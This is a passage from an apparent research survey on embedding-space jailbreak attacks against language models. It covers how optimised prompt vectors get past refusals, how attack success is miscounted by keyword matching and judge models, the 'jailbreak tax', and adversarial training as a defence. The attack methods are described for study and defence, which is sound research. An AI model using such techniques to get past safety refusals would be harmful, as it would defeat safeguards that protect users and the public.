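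The overall figure combines two benchmarks with different results. Both judges found harmful content in 74.7% of AdvBench replies but only 45.7% of HarmBench replies. On HarmBench, 84.5% of replies contained no refusal phrase, so in at least 38.7% there was no refusal phrase and at least one judge found no harmful content. The judges disagreed on some of these, but the share of HarmBench replies that drifted from the request could still be well above a fifth.

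### A comparison in the method's favour

Replies that neither refuse nor provide anything harmful are also common when the prompt's vectors stay fixed. In the same team's tests, they made up 32.7% of replies when the attack added free vectors and left the request's own embeddings unchanged, compared with 19.0% for the in-place method. For two attacks that add ordinary tokens, the shares were 24.3% and 32.0%.

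These percentages partly reflect how often each attack got past a refusal. Comparing only the replies without a refusal phrase is fairer, and it widens the gap. By the paper's figures, the judges agreed that about 26% of these replies were safe when the attack changed the request's embeddings in place, compared with about 54% when it added vectors. The opposite result would be more likely if changing the request's own embeddings were especially destructive.

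The comparison is still not a clean test of where the request is stored, because the in-place method had up to four attempts while the others had one, and its successive targets were meant to draw out fuller replies. A fair comparison would give every method the same number of attempts and the same targets.

The targets also named the subject of each request, and Li and colleagues keep this wording so that the reply stays on the original request. As in the earlier experiments, the on-topic replies may therefore result as much from the target as from the surviving embeddings.

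Details that appear only in the prompt would separate the two. Someone could optimise the vectors of the full soup question towards "Sure, here is a recipe for leek soup", then check whether the recipe serves six and leaves out cream. The target contains neither requirement, so if the recipe reliably met both, the model would have to be using the prompt. The unmodified question would be needed as a control, because models sometimes fail to follow such details even when the vectors are unchanged.

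### Benchmark questions under a small bound

Researchers have applied the same assumption, that a small enough change leaves a question intact, to model testing. Developers test models on public sets of questions, which sometimes leak into the training data, so a model can score well from memory. Rewriting the questions might prevent this, but it could also make them easier or harder.

Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, leave the text alone and change its embeddings. A small neural network reads a question's vectors and produces an adjustment for every coordinate. The program passes each raw value g through the formula

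δ = ζ × tanh(g)

The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so δ never exceeds the bound ζ and needs no separate projection. With ζ = 0.001, a raw value of 0.5 becomes 0.00046 and 3 becomes 0.000995. The researchers train the small network on 400 benchmark questions to make the contaminated model's output resemble that of an earlier version with less exposure to the benchmark.

In one test, Llama 3 was trained on leaked questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, with each question repeated three times. Its accuracy on those questions was 98.6%, compared with 47.4% for a copy not trained on them. The adjustments lowered the contaminated model's accuracy to 53.6%. On leaked MMLU questions, they lowered it from 92.1% to 74.1%, still well above the clean copy's 57.6%.

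Accuracy could fall because the model had stopped relying on memory or because the adjustments had spoiled the questions. Chai and colleagues therefore also tested each model on the other benchmark, which had not leaked. For Llama 3 with a bound of 0.001, accuracy there changed by about 4 percentage points. This is better evidence that a request survives than a count of harmful replies, because the right answer to an exam question depends on its details and no target string supplies the subject. But accuracy is an average, so answers that changed from right to wrong could have cancelled out others that changed from wrong to right.

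The effect on these unrelated questions grew with the bound, from zero at 0.00001 to 6–10 percentage points at 0.01. The larger bound also removed almost all of the advantage from memorisation, so the researchers had to choose between correcting the scores and preserving other abilities.

Their direct check of meaning is much weaker. They compared the original and adjusted embeddings by cosine similarity and found values close to 1, but the bound on the adjustment almost guarantees this. If a vector has 4,096 coordinates and a length of 1.28, changing each coordinate by 0.001 moves the vector by 0.064, and its cosine similarity to the original can't fall below 0.998. Paraphrased questions scored lower than adjusted ones. A good paraphrase means the same as the original, so its lower score suggests that the measure reflects how close the vectors are and is only loosely related to meaning.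 Chai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that every question keeps its meaning or difficulty.

### When the text survives but the answer doesn't

Changing the embeddings can do much more damage when the bound is larger and the objective is hostile, even if every token stays the same. In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked models to give an answer and then explain it. They changed the question's embeddings to disrupt the explanation while keeping the answer correct. They took five steps, and after each one they clipped the total change to every coordinate to a fixed limit (an L-infinity bound).

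The answer often changed anyway. On one-step arithmetic problems that each model had first solved correctly, Llama 3 then gave a wrong answer 70% of the time, Qwen2.5 98% and Mistral 12%. On Llama 3, larger balls produced more wrong answers. The optimisation was meant to preserve the answers, so these errors were side effects of the attempt to disrupt the explanation.

The bound for these problems was 0.02. The paper's formula applies it directly to each coordinate, although the text calls it a percentage of the embedding space. If the formula is right, the bound is 20 times Chai and colleagues' limit and close to the 0.03 that Li and colleagues' step budget allows. Moving the vectors that far can evidently ruin an answer that depends on exact numbers. Li and colleagues' requests would rarely reveal this kind of damage, because a reply can be harmful and on topic without getting any particular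 number right.

A model can process a sum correctly and still get it wrong, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the altered embeddings lost the question. Jiang and colleagues had people check whether altered questions kept their meaning, but only for a separate method that inserts visible tokens. People can't read altered embeddings this way, so the main evidence of which question the model processed is the working in its answer.

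In one printed example, Alyssa has given seven of a dog's puppies to friends and has five left, and the model must work out how many there were at first. With the altered embeddings, Llama 3 answered 15. In its explanation, it used the right numbers and added seven and five to get 12, but then said 12 was "not one of the options", though the question had none, and started again. It repeated the same calculation until the output ended.

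## Does staying close to real tokens keep the meaning?

Nearest-token projection, which returned Li and colleagues' original prompts, uses only the table of token embeddings. It ignores what the rest of the model does with the vectors, so it can miss a change of meaning.

### The region around a token

Each token's embedding is surrounded by a region of all the vectors that are closer to it than to any other token's embedding. All of these vectors project to that token.

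Suppose a toy vocabulary has three tokens: "soup" at (0.30, −0.10), "stew" at (0.30, 0.30) and "bicycle" at (−0.50, −0.10). An optimiser moves the vector for "soup" to (0.30, 0.05). It is now 0.15 from "soup", 0.25 from "stew" and about 0.81 from "bicycle", so it still projects to "soup". Suppose also that the model writes a soup recipe when the second coordinate is below zero and a cake recipe when it is above. The move then changes the recipe from soup to cake without changing the projected text.

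*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) proves with a short argument about distance that every region contains infinitely many vectors. The closest neighbour of "soup" is 0.40 away. Any vector less than 0.20 from "soup" is therefore more than 0.20 from every other token, so "soup" is still its nearest token. The region can extend further where there are no close neighbours. For example, the vector (0.00, −0.10) is 0.30 from "soup" but 0.50 from both other tokens.

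The result of a projection also depends on how nearness is measured. Li and colleagues use cosine similarity, while Khashabi and colleagues choose the token with the highest dot product, which favours long embeddings. In the toy example, the two rules would give different words for the moved vector, which has a higher cosine similarity with "soup" (0.88, against 0.81 for "stew") but a higher dot product with "stew" (0.105, against 0.085). The half-distance argument holds for any true measure of distance, but the dot product isn't one.

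Models can respond differently to vectors that share a nearest token. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) describes tests with points on the line between the embeddings for "cats" and "dogs". The model treated the mixture as an animal, but whether that animal meowed depended on the mixture's position along the line. Nearest-token projection would label every point on the line as either "cats" or "dogs".

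### Vectors that do one task and project to another

Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for vectors whose effect did not match their projected text. They used prompt tuning on GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters. Each item, such as a film review, stayed as text, and the free vectors had to make the model classify it correctly. The loss had two parts:

task loss + γ × average squared L2 distance from the embeddings of a chosen text

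This is the same kind of soft anchor that Li and colleagues use, except that the chosen text had nothing to do with the task. The researchers used 62 such texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection of text. For comparison, they also trained the same number of vectors from the same starting point without the distance penalty.

| Task | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy near an unrelated text | Relative loss of accuracy | Word overlap with the unrelated text |
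|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two grades | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Opinion or fact | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

Averaged over the five tasks, the overlap was 94% and the relative loss of accuracy was 1.4%. An overlap of 94% or more usually meant that at most one word was wrong. Some projections matched perfectly. One set of vectors sorted news with 89.2% accuracy but projected exactly to an instruction about drawing a conclusion from two facts. Another graded film reviews and projected to a line of program code.

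When a word did change, the new word sometimes revealed the real task, a clue that is missing when every word matches. For example, in a sentence about "passive sheep", vectors trained to grade film reviews turned "passive" into "terrible".

Larger models showed the effect more strongly. On the two-grade film reviews, with the overlap kept above 98%, accuracy fell by 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and 0.2% for the largest (1.5 billion). Very short texts were harder to imitate. With four tokens the overlap stayed below 60%, but with 14 or more it was close to 100%.

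Vectors trained to project to a correct description of the task did no better than vectors trained to project to an unrelated text. Khashabi and colleagues wrote five descriptions for each task, and the vectors trained to project to them lost 1.6% of their accuracy on average. If the meaning of the nearby text mattered much, these vectors should have done better than the others, although there was so little accuracy left to gain that a small advantage would be hard to detect. The researchers attribute the result to the model's many layers, which can turn small differences within a token's region into large differences in output.

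Unchanged text after projection therefore doesn't show whether the meaning has changed. Khashabi and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps towards a task that conflicted with the text. Li and colleagues' much shorter runs aimed at the original subject, so changing it would have done little to help the optimisation. The vectors in the 2021 experiment also encoded a general task, while the particular review or news story stayed as text. The experiment shows that a prompt's projected text can be completely misleading, but not how often this happens with specific requests.

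Khashabi and colleagues also considered a problem close to from-scratch optimisation. They doubted that gradients could recover a meaningful question from a question-answering model and the answer "Joe Biden". They expected the optimiser to find an input that makes the answer likely, but one that is probably neither fluent nor a description of Biden.

### Distance and direction

In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) set a hard limit on how far an optimised embedding could move from a real word's embedding. They used three models that take a text prompt and generate, detect or classify images. They started with the embedding of an ordinary word, such as "cat", and optimised it to represent something else, such as a vase. The embedding could move at most a tenth, a fifth, half or all of the distance from the starting word to its nearest neighbour.

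Raising the limit on how far the embedding could move from the original word stopped improving performance at half the distance to the nearest other token. Within that limit, the original word is still the nearest token. Across 40 concepts, starting from a related word gave no clear advantage over starting from an unrelated one.

Trabucco and colleagues fitted a linear map that converts one model's word embeddings into another's. Ordinary words worked almost as well after this conversion, whether or not they had a little random noise added, but optimised vectors usually lost much of their effect. This suggests that the noise preserved the words' meaning, while the optimised vectors relied on something specific to one model. The comparison isn't exact, because the noise had a fixed size and the limit on the optimised vectors varied from word to word. The experiment also used image models,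 which process prompts differently from chat models.

Language models are also sensitive to small optimised changes, and defenders can use this. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, change a prompt's embeddings to make the continuation less toxic. They add random noise to the embeddings several times, score the toxicity of each continuation, and use the differences between scores to estimate which direction lowers toxicity. A few steps in that direction are usually enough, and the method needs no gradients from the model.

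Saglam and Kalogerias tested this on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. GPT-2 Large wrote at least one toxic continuation in three attempts for 63.9% of the prompts without the method and 0.3% with it. Yet the optimised vectors had stayed within their regions, so every prompt still projected exactly to its original tokens. The tests measured toxicity and fluency, so the results don't show how often the continuations also changed the subject.

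They limited how far the vectors could turn away from their original directions. A stricter limit made the continuations more fluent but also more toxic, and so closer to what the model would have written anyway. An optimiser needs some freedom to turn the vectors if it is to change the output, and that freedom may also let the meaning shift.

Meaning also drifts as changes get larger. Before the replies that Yuan and colleagues collected became unrelated or unreadable, some kept the general subject but lost part of the request. This partial drift is the hardest failure to notice. For example, a reply might describe leek soup in general terms without giving a recipe. *Mapping the semantic void III*, a LessWrong post, tracks a similar decay in GPT-J by moving embeddings at random over various distances and collecting the model's definitions of the results.

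### Vectors far from any text

Bailey and colleagues warn that comparing unanchored vectors with words may be misleading, because the vectors end up away from real text. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest one reason in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*. Tokens are sparse in the large embedding space, so even the nearest one is probably a long way from the vector, and replacing the vector with that token discards a lot of information.

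Patel and colleagues distinguish two properties that a projected prompt should have, scrutability (a person can make sense of it) and faithfulness (it captures what the vectors do). They propose three measures of faithfulness: the distance between the vectors and the nearest tokens, the difference between the outputs the two produce, and the difference in how well the two perform a task.

These measures can give different results. The vectors that sorted news were close to an instruction about combining two facts, so they would score well on distance. But that instruction, given to the model as ordinary text, would be very unlikely to make it sort news. Similarly, in a successful embedding attack, the vectors produce an answer where the projected text would produce a refusal, so the text doesn't accurately describe what the vectors do. The request may still have survived if the refusal is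 the only thing that changed.

Making automatically discovered prompts easier to read makes them less effective. Patel and colleagues searched for real words that would help a small model, DistilGPT2, classify film reviews. A five-word prompt reached 81% accuracy when accuracy was the only goal, 71% when the search also included a small reward for readability, and 50%, no better than guessing, when readability was the only goal.

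The readability score was perplexity, so the more "readable" prompts still made little sense. The prompt that scored 71% was "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". When readability was the only goal, one longer prompt was "Options" followed by "Info" again and again.

### Asking the model what the vectors mean

Another approach is to have the model describe the optimised vectors. A blog post, *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), describes an experiment with four vectors trained to affect Google's Gemma 3 in the same way as the instruction "Be concise". Placed before the user's message, they closed 97% of the gap between the model's behaviour without the instruction and with it. But their nearest tokens included "London" and a Korean word for "became", and the model's descriptions of them were confused. One was just "Rewrite."

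Vectors trained to make the model reply in Spanish caused a different problem. When the model tried to describe them, it wrote its descriptions in Spanish, following the instruction while explaining it.

Training the vectors inside a sentence frame, such as "Be ___" or "You should ___", made the model's descriptions of them much clearer. The vectors now closed 99% of the gap, and the model described them as "Be concise." It described the other set in English, as "Please respond in Spanish."

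The post also compares the model's internal activations using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them down into features that each tend to respond to a recognisable concept. In one middle layer, the real instruction to be concise activated 532 features. The vectors without a frame activated only five of these, mostly ones that respond to noise and anomalies. The vectors trained in a frame activated 36 of them, including features for brevity and summaries. For the Spanish instruction, the real text activated 210 features, of which the vectors without a frame activated 10 and those trained in a frame activated 27.

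Both kinds of vectors made the model concise, but their internal effects differed greatly. Even the framed vectors shared only about 7% of the real instruction's features. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how many features a paraphrase such as "Keep it short" shares with "Be concise".

A model's descriptions can also include invented details. In a third test, the researchers produced a brooding literary style by altering the model's activations, without a written instruction, and the vectors imitated that style. The model described these vectors as "Emulate J.G. Ballard", which seems reasonable, but it also named characters who appear not to exist.

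Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, got descriptions without training the vectors in a frame. They copied the activations that the vectors cause in one layer into a second run of the model, after several example task descriptions. The model then continued the pattern by writing another description. For vectors trained on film reviews, Llama 2 correctly described the task as identifying whether a text's sentiment was positive or negative.

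The descriptions became more accurate as the vectors got better at their task. The examples probably did not supply the answer, because relevant labels still appeared when the researchers replaced the examples with an empty or nonsensical prompt. However, some descriptions were unclear, especially early in training. The tasks all involved sorting text into a few classes, which is much simpler than a request for a soup for six with no cream.

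### What would count as evidence?

Suppose the optimised vectors of the full soup question still project to the original words. A researcher could test whether the request survived by asking the model to paraphrase the question. The attack might interfere with this test, just as the Spanish vectors interfered with their own description, because vectors fitted to produce "Sure, here is a recipe for leek soup" could easily produce that sentence instead of a paraphrase. A narrower question may work better, such as how many people the soup is for, because the number six appears in the prompt but not in the target. Repeating the test with random noise of the same size as the optimised change would show how much confusion any change that large causes.

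The topic of the reply is easier to check, but it is weaker evidence unless the target names no subject, as in Schwinn and colleagues' test with fictional authors.

Internal features could provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. A researcher could compare the features activated by the altered question with those activated by the original, a paraphrase and a question about a different dish. If the request survived, the altered question should resemble the paraphrase more than the question about the other dish. The comparison would have to cover several layers. Trabucco and colleagues optimised the vector for "strawberry" to make an image generator draw a sombrero. When they used only the early layers of the model's text-processing part, the generator still drew strawberries, and the sombrero appeared only once they included the later layers. A check on the early layers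 alone would have suggested that the original word was intact.

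## How is loss of the request measured, and how far do success rates mislead?

Papers on attacks rarely include checks like these. Most report a single success rate, and whether a cake recipe counts towards it depends on how the researchers score replies.

Keyword matching searches a reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts a success if it finds none. Xu's three-part rule also checks the reply's opening and looks for repetition. Some researchers instead ask a judge model whether the reply contains harmful material, or have it rate how useful the reply would be to the person who asked. The three methods would probably give quite different results for the following replies to a disallowed request.

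| Reply | Keyword matching | Judge of harm | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full answer that ends with a warning | Often a failure | Success | High |
| One word repeated | Success | Failure | Near zero |
| A harmless answer to a different question | Success | Failure | Should be low |
| Harmful advice on a different subject | Success | Could go either way | Should be low |
| The request repeated, with nothing after it | Success | Could go either way | Low |

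A judge of harm can't show whether a response answers a harmless request. If someone asks for leek soup, a soup recipe and a cake recipe are equally safe.

### Keywords against judges

In their 2026 comparison, Li and colleagues scored the same replies by keywords and by two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Under the second measure, a reply counted as a success only if both judges rated it harmful. The gap mentioned earlier for added vectors on Llama-3.2 was on AdvBench, where the success rate was 82.69% by keywords and 18.08% by the judges. The gap was wider on HarmBench, at 92.19% against 16.88%.

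Keyword matching can also understate the success rate. When the attack changed the prompt's own vectors on Qwen3, the success rate on AdvBench was 38.65% by keywords and 72.69% by the judges. Some harmful replies ended with a reminder that the activity was illegal, and others used words such as "dangerous" in the middle of their instructions. The keyword search took these words as signs of refusal and counted the replies as failures.

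The next table shows how often the keyword rule contradicted both judges for four models on both benchmarks. Beam search, in the last row, builds the added text by repeatedly extending the most promising of several candidates.

| Attack | Keywords say success, both judges say safe | Keywords say refusal, both judges say harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt's own vectors | 19.0% | 21.8% | 41% |
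| Adding vectors | 32.7% | 14.6% | 47% |
| Adding tokens by gradient search | 32.0% | 8.0% | 40% |
| Adding tokens by beam search | 24.3% | 4.9% | 29% |

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a success rate. For the attack in the first row, the overall rate is 72% by keywords and 64% by the judges. The rates differ by only eight points, even though the keyword rule was wrong on two replies in five, according to both judges.

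The errors also affected the attack itself, because Li and colleagues' program used keywords to decide when to stop. An off-topic reply could end the attempts on a request, while a harmful reply that included a warning would trigger another attempt.

### What the miscounted replies contained

Li and colleagues found four recurring patterns among the replies that the keyword search had wrongly counted as successes, and these patterns differ in what they suggest about whether the request was lost.

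The request is most clearly lost when the output substitutes other content, like the baking ingredients described earlier. Repetitive output leaves almost nothing to compare with the request. A refusal in another language may involve no loss, while a change of genre keeps the subject but loses the task.

Some replies had the right subject and format but no content. One was introduced as a manual but then listed nine chapter titles, from the introduction to the index, with no text under any of them.

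Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into less widely spoken languages. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases when judged by keywords, but in only four when judged by a usefulness score. In 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed from one model, the model had simply translated the request back into English. Such a reply preserves the request almost word for word but doesn't answer it.

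### Refused, incomplete or unfaithful

In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu and colleagues sort failed attacks into three categories. In a *direct refusal*, the model declines from the start. An *incomplete* reply begins as if to comply but never supplies the content. For example, it might say "Sure, here is a recipe for leek soup" and stop. An *unfaithful* reply supplies content that is off topic, unrealistic or changed in some other way. In one of their examples, the model answered a question about real life as if it were about a video game.

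Of the three, only an unfaithful reply is good evidence that the request was lost. An incomplete reply may repeat the request exactly, and a refusal may show that the model recognised it.

The mix of failures in the 800 hand-labelled replies varied between models. About 90% of attacks failed on both Llama-2 and Gemma-2, but Llama-2 mostly refused outright, whereas Gemma-2 almost always gave incomplete or unfaithful replies. Keyword matching would make Gemma-2 look far easier to attack than Llama-2, although their true success rates were about the same.

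Judge models had trouble with the same replies. The three existing judges that Zhu and colleagues tested never counted a direct refusal as a success, but they often counted incomplete and unfaithful replies. On Gemma-2, the true success rate was 10%, but their verdicts put it as high as 40%. Zhu and colleagues then gave their own judge stricter instructions, and it agreed with the human labels on 86% of the Gemma-2 replies, more than any of the others. But agreement is a poor guide to a judge's quality when successes are rare. About 90% of these attacks had failed, so a judge that rejected every reply would have agreed with the labels about 90% of the time.

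### How far can judges be trusted?

An attack's reported success rate can depend more on which model judges the replies than on which attack is used. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) gave three small models the same instructions for judging replies. For one attack that adds optimised tokens, the reported success rate on 50 requests was 6% with one judge and 88% with another. They ran the attack separately for each judge, so some of that difference may come from variation between runs.

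The scoring method can also reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack with success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a fixed rule. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so Haiku looked more vulnerable than Sonnet instead of less.

Automated judges can also understate success rates by missing harmful replies. On 596 replies with human labels, *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that three general chat models, used as judges, caught between 6% and 65% of the truly harmful replies. A classifier trained for the task caught 97%, but about one in six of the replies it flagged were not harmful. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) combined three automated evaluators. The combination agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 examples and rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed 23.6% of the real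 successes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more pessimistic about automated judges, finding that they did little better than chance against 6,642 human labels on replies produced under attack. However, people labelled only replies that another automated judge had marked as harmful. This left out the obvious refusals, which judges handle well. The result therefore shows that judges struggle to separate real successes from apparent ones, which is harder than judging all replies.

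On some requests in that study, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. This matters for rules that require two judges to agree, such as Li and colleagues'. Suppose each judge wrongly accepts 10% of failed replies. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 1% of failed replies, but if they make the same mistakes, both will accept the full 10%. Li and colleagues' judges gave the same verdict on 88.0% of replies, but that figure doesn't measure how often both were wrong.

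### The case against empty successes

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that translated questions into Scots Gaelic. Most of the replies they got were vacuous or incoherent. They argue that many researchers had exaggerated how well their attacks worked by counting every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success.

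Their StrongREJECT benchmark has 313 disallowed questions with answers that people can check. A judge model decides whether the reply refuses, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. A refusal scores zero, and so does a reply with the lowest rating on both scales.

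Souly and colleagues compared automated scores with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overestimated success by 0.484 on average, while the StrongREJECT score overestimated it by 0.012. For attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the keyword ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so attacks that ranked higher by keyword matching tended to rank lower with human raters. When Davis and colleagues applied a similar rule to the same labelled replies, it marked 994 as successes, 716 of them wrongly.

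The StrongREJECT formula has no separate term for relevance. The judge is given the question and should take it into account, but a reply that is specific and convincing about the wrong subject may still score highly. Zhu and colleagues report two scores from a small model trained to imitate this judge. It gave 0.13 to a reply that only repeated the request, but 0.93 to the gardening advice based on a pun, so the high score here did not mean that the reply had answered the request.

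### The jailbreak tax

An attack may get an answer out of a model but make the answer worse. Souly and colleagues tested for this by applying 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model without safety training and so with no refusals to overcome. They also tested GPT-4o on harmless exam questions with the attacks applied. In both experiments, the attacks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to reduce answer quality the most.

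Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with questions that have known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse harmless questions about maths or biology, used attacks to overcome the refusals, and marked the answers. The tax is

(accuracy before the refusal training − accuracy under attack) / accuracy before the refusal training

and it counts only questions that the model answered, so a refusal doesn't add to the tax. (Where the researchers used an instruction instead of training, "before" means without the instruction.)

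The largest tax was 92%, for an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt. On Llama 3.1 70B, the same attack had a tax of 91% on school maths problems, which would reduce accuracy from 93.9% to about 8%. Other attacks, including one that fills the prompt with example dialogues, barely reduced accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack got an answer and how much it reduced accuracy.

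A high tax doesn't necessarily mean the model lost the question. In one printed example, the model had to compare two workers' pay after several raises. It described the right situation but made an arithmetic error when applying the raises, and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20.

Multiple-choice questions cause the opposite problem, because a model that has lost the question can still guess. Llama 3.1 70B normally answered 79.2% of the four-option biology questions correctly. If an attack erased the question completely and the model chose at random, its accuracy would be 25% and the tax only 68%.

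Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones, but later research at Anthropic found that more capable models lost less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 attacks on five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed its maximum amount of reasoning. Most of these attacks disguised the question in a code that the weaker models often couldn't read, so part of their drop in accuracy came from losing the request itself. Accuracy also fell more on tasks that needed more reasoning. The team tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, so the measured losses are smaller than they would be for an attacker who tried only one.

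Neither of these studies includes an attack on embeddings, so their figures don't show what optimised vectors cost.

### Picking the request out of a list

Success rates and accuracy both depend on more than whether the request survived. To measure survival alone, a researcher could show a judge only the reply and ask which of ten requests it answers. If the reply contains no trace of the request, the judge can only guess and will be right one time in ten on average.

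This 10% chance level is exact only if each request on the list is the correct answer equally often. A judge that always picks the same request will then also score 10%. One correct choice means little, so the test needs many replies. With 60 replies, matching the number of targets Xu used, guessing would give six correct choices on average, and 11 or more only about 3% of the time.

The researcher can also correct for lucky guesses. Suppose the judge always recognises the request when the reply reveals it, and guesses otherwise. If a share r of replies reveal the request, the judge's expected accuracy a is r + (1 − r)/10, which gives

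r = (a − 0.1) / 0.9

If the judge chose correctly for 33 of the 60 replies, a would be 55% and r would be 50%.

All ten requests should ask for leek soup but differ in their details, such as one for six people without cream and another for two people with potatoes. If the other nine were about bicycles and cakes, the judge would need only the subject, which the target string already names. The researcher should also remove the opening of each reply and any passage that merely restates the request. Otherwise, replies that only translated the question, like those Nguyen and colleagues found, would get full marks.

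Davis and colleagues use a related method to decide whether an attack succeeded. One model reads only the reply and infers the request that its content would answer, leaving out anything the reply repeats or declines to do. A second model, the judge, compares this reconstruction with each of five decoys, which are similar to the original request but ask for something different. The reconstruction must match the original better than most of the decoys do, and the judge may decide that neither matches.

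This method, which reconstructs the request from the reply, almost never counted a refusal as a success. But it failed to match the original request for about 40% of the replies that people had labelled as substantive answers. Choosing the request from a list should be easier than reconstructing it without one, but would still miss some good answers, since a soup recipe may suit six people without saying so. A researcher would therefore need to run the same test on replies to the unaltered questions to find out what score is achievable.

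In optimisation from scratch, if all ten requests share the target "Sure, here is a recipe for leek soup" and the same starting inputs, they also share the same optimised vectors, so no judge can score above 10% on this test in the long run, even if the recipes are good. If a judge scored well above 10% on anchored optimisation with the same list and target, the extra details must have come from the prompt.

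## Why do defenders limit the perturbation when they train on these attacks?

Developers can also use embedding attacks to make a model safer. In *adversarial training*, they attack the model while it is learning and adjust its weights so that it refuses despite the attack. Attacks on text are slow because a search for added tokens can take thousands of passes through the model. Xhonneux and colleagues instead attack the prompt's own embedding vectors, which takes ten steps, and they keep each vector within a small distance of its original value.

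### An attack inside the training loop

Their method, continuous adversarial training, alternates between attacking the model and correcting it. Each harmful request in the training data comes with a target string y, which the model should not write, and a refusal r, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." With the weights fixed, the attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the target most likely:

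δ* = the δ that maximises log p(y | E + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i

The defender then holds δ* fixed and changes the weights to reduce

−log p(r | E + δ*) + log p(y | E + δ*) − log p(a | H)

The refusal term, −log p(r | E + δ*), falls as the refusal becomes more likely, and the target term, log p(y | E + δ*), falls as the target becomes less likely. The last term, in which H is a harmless question and a is a good answer to it, keeps the model useful.

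Suppose that under attack the refusal has a probability of 0.1 and the target 0.6. The refusal term, −log p, is 2.30 and the target term, log p, is −0.51, so they add up to 1.79. If an update changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.1, the sum falls to 0.36 − 2.30, or about −1.9. The target term has no lower limit, because log p keeps falling as p approaches zero. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate the training, and that models stopped answering harmless requests when it was pushed too low. They therefore almost stop rewarding further decreases once the term reaches about −5, where the target has a probability of 0.7%.

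They also propose a variant, CAPO, that needs no harmless examples. It compares the model with its original version, whose probabilities are p₀:

h = log [p(r | E + δ*) / p₀(r | E)] − log [p(y | E + δ*) / p₀(y | E)]

The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², so training pushes the gap h towards a fixed value, 1/(2β). With β = 0.25 that value is 2, so the probability of the refusal relative to the target should rise by a factor of about 7. A larger gap increases the loss.

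R2D2, an earlier method that searches for added tokens during training, needs 2,570 forward and backward passes for one attack, while an embedding attack needs 20. For the whole training, the paper reports that CAPO needs 299 times less computation than R2D2. By the paper's totals, the basic method needs about 708 times less than R2D2.

### When refusing is the wrong lesson

Adversarial training comes from image classification, where a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so the trainer knows the right label for it. Training a model to refuse similarly assumes that a slightly altered harmful request is still harmful, so refusal is still the right response.

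Suppose a developer has forbidden a model to give advice on pruning roses. After a small perturbation to the embeddings of a question about roses, the model still processes them as a question about roses, so refusing is correct. After a large one, the model might process them as a question about baking a cake, or as no question at all, but the training data would still give "Sorry, I can't do that" as the right reply. Over many examples, the model could learn to refuse cake questions and unclear inputs.

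Of the two terms that use the attack, this affects only the refusal term, which is right only while the input still asks for the forbidden thing. The target term makes sense whatever the vectors mean, since the model shouldn't explain pruning in reply to a question about cake.

A radius of 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length keeps each vector close to its token. At 10%, a vector of average length can turn by at most 6 degrees, and its cosine similarity to the original stays above 0.99. But a vector close to its token may not keep the token's meaning, as the tests of nearest-token projection showed. Xhonneux and colleagues do not report how the model interprets their perturbed prompts. The target string offers some protection, because optimising for an opening about roses is unlikely to turn the prompt into a question about cake. The perturbation seems more likely to make the prompt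 unclear than to change it into a different question.

### Robustness and usefulness

Xhonneux and colleagues tested each model on 40 harmful requests and 40 harmless ones, such as "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake". The table gives results before and after the basic method. In the rewriting attack, a second language model keeps rephrasing the request.

| Model | Token-swapping attack succeeds | Rewriting attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
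|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% |
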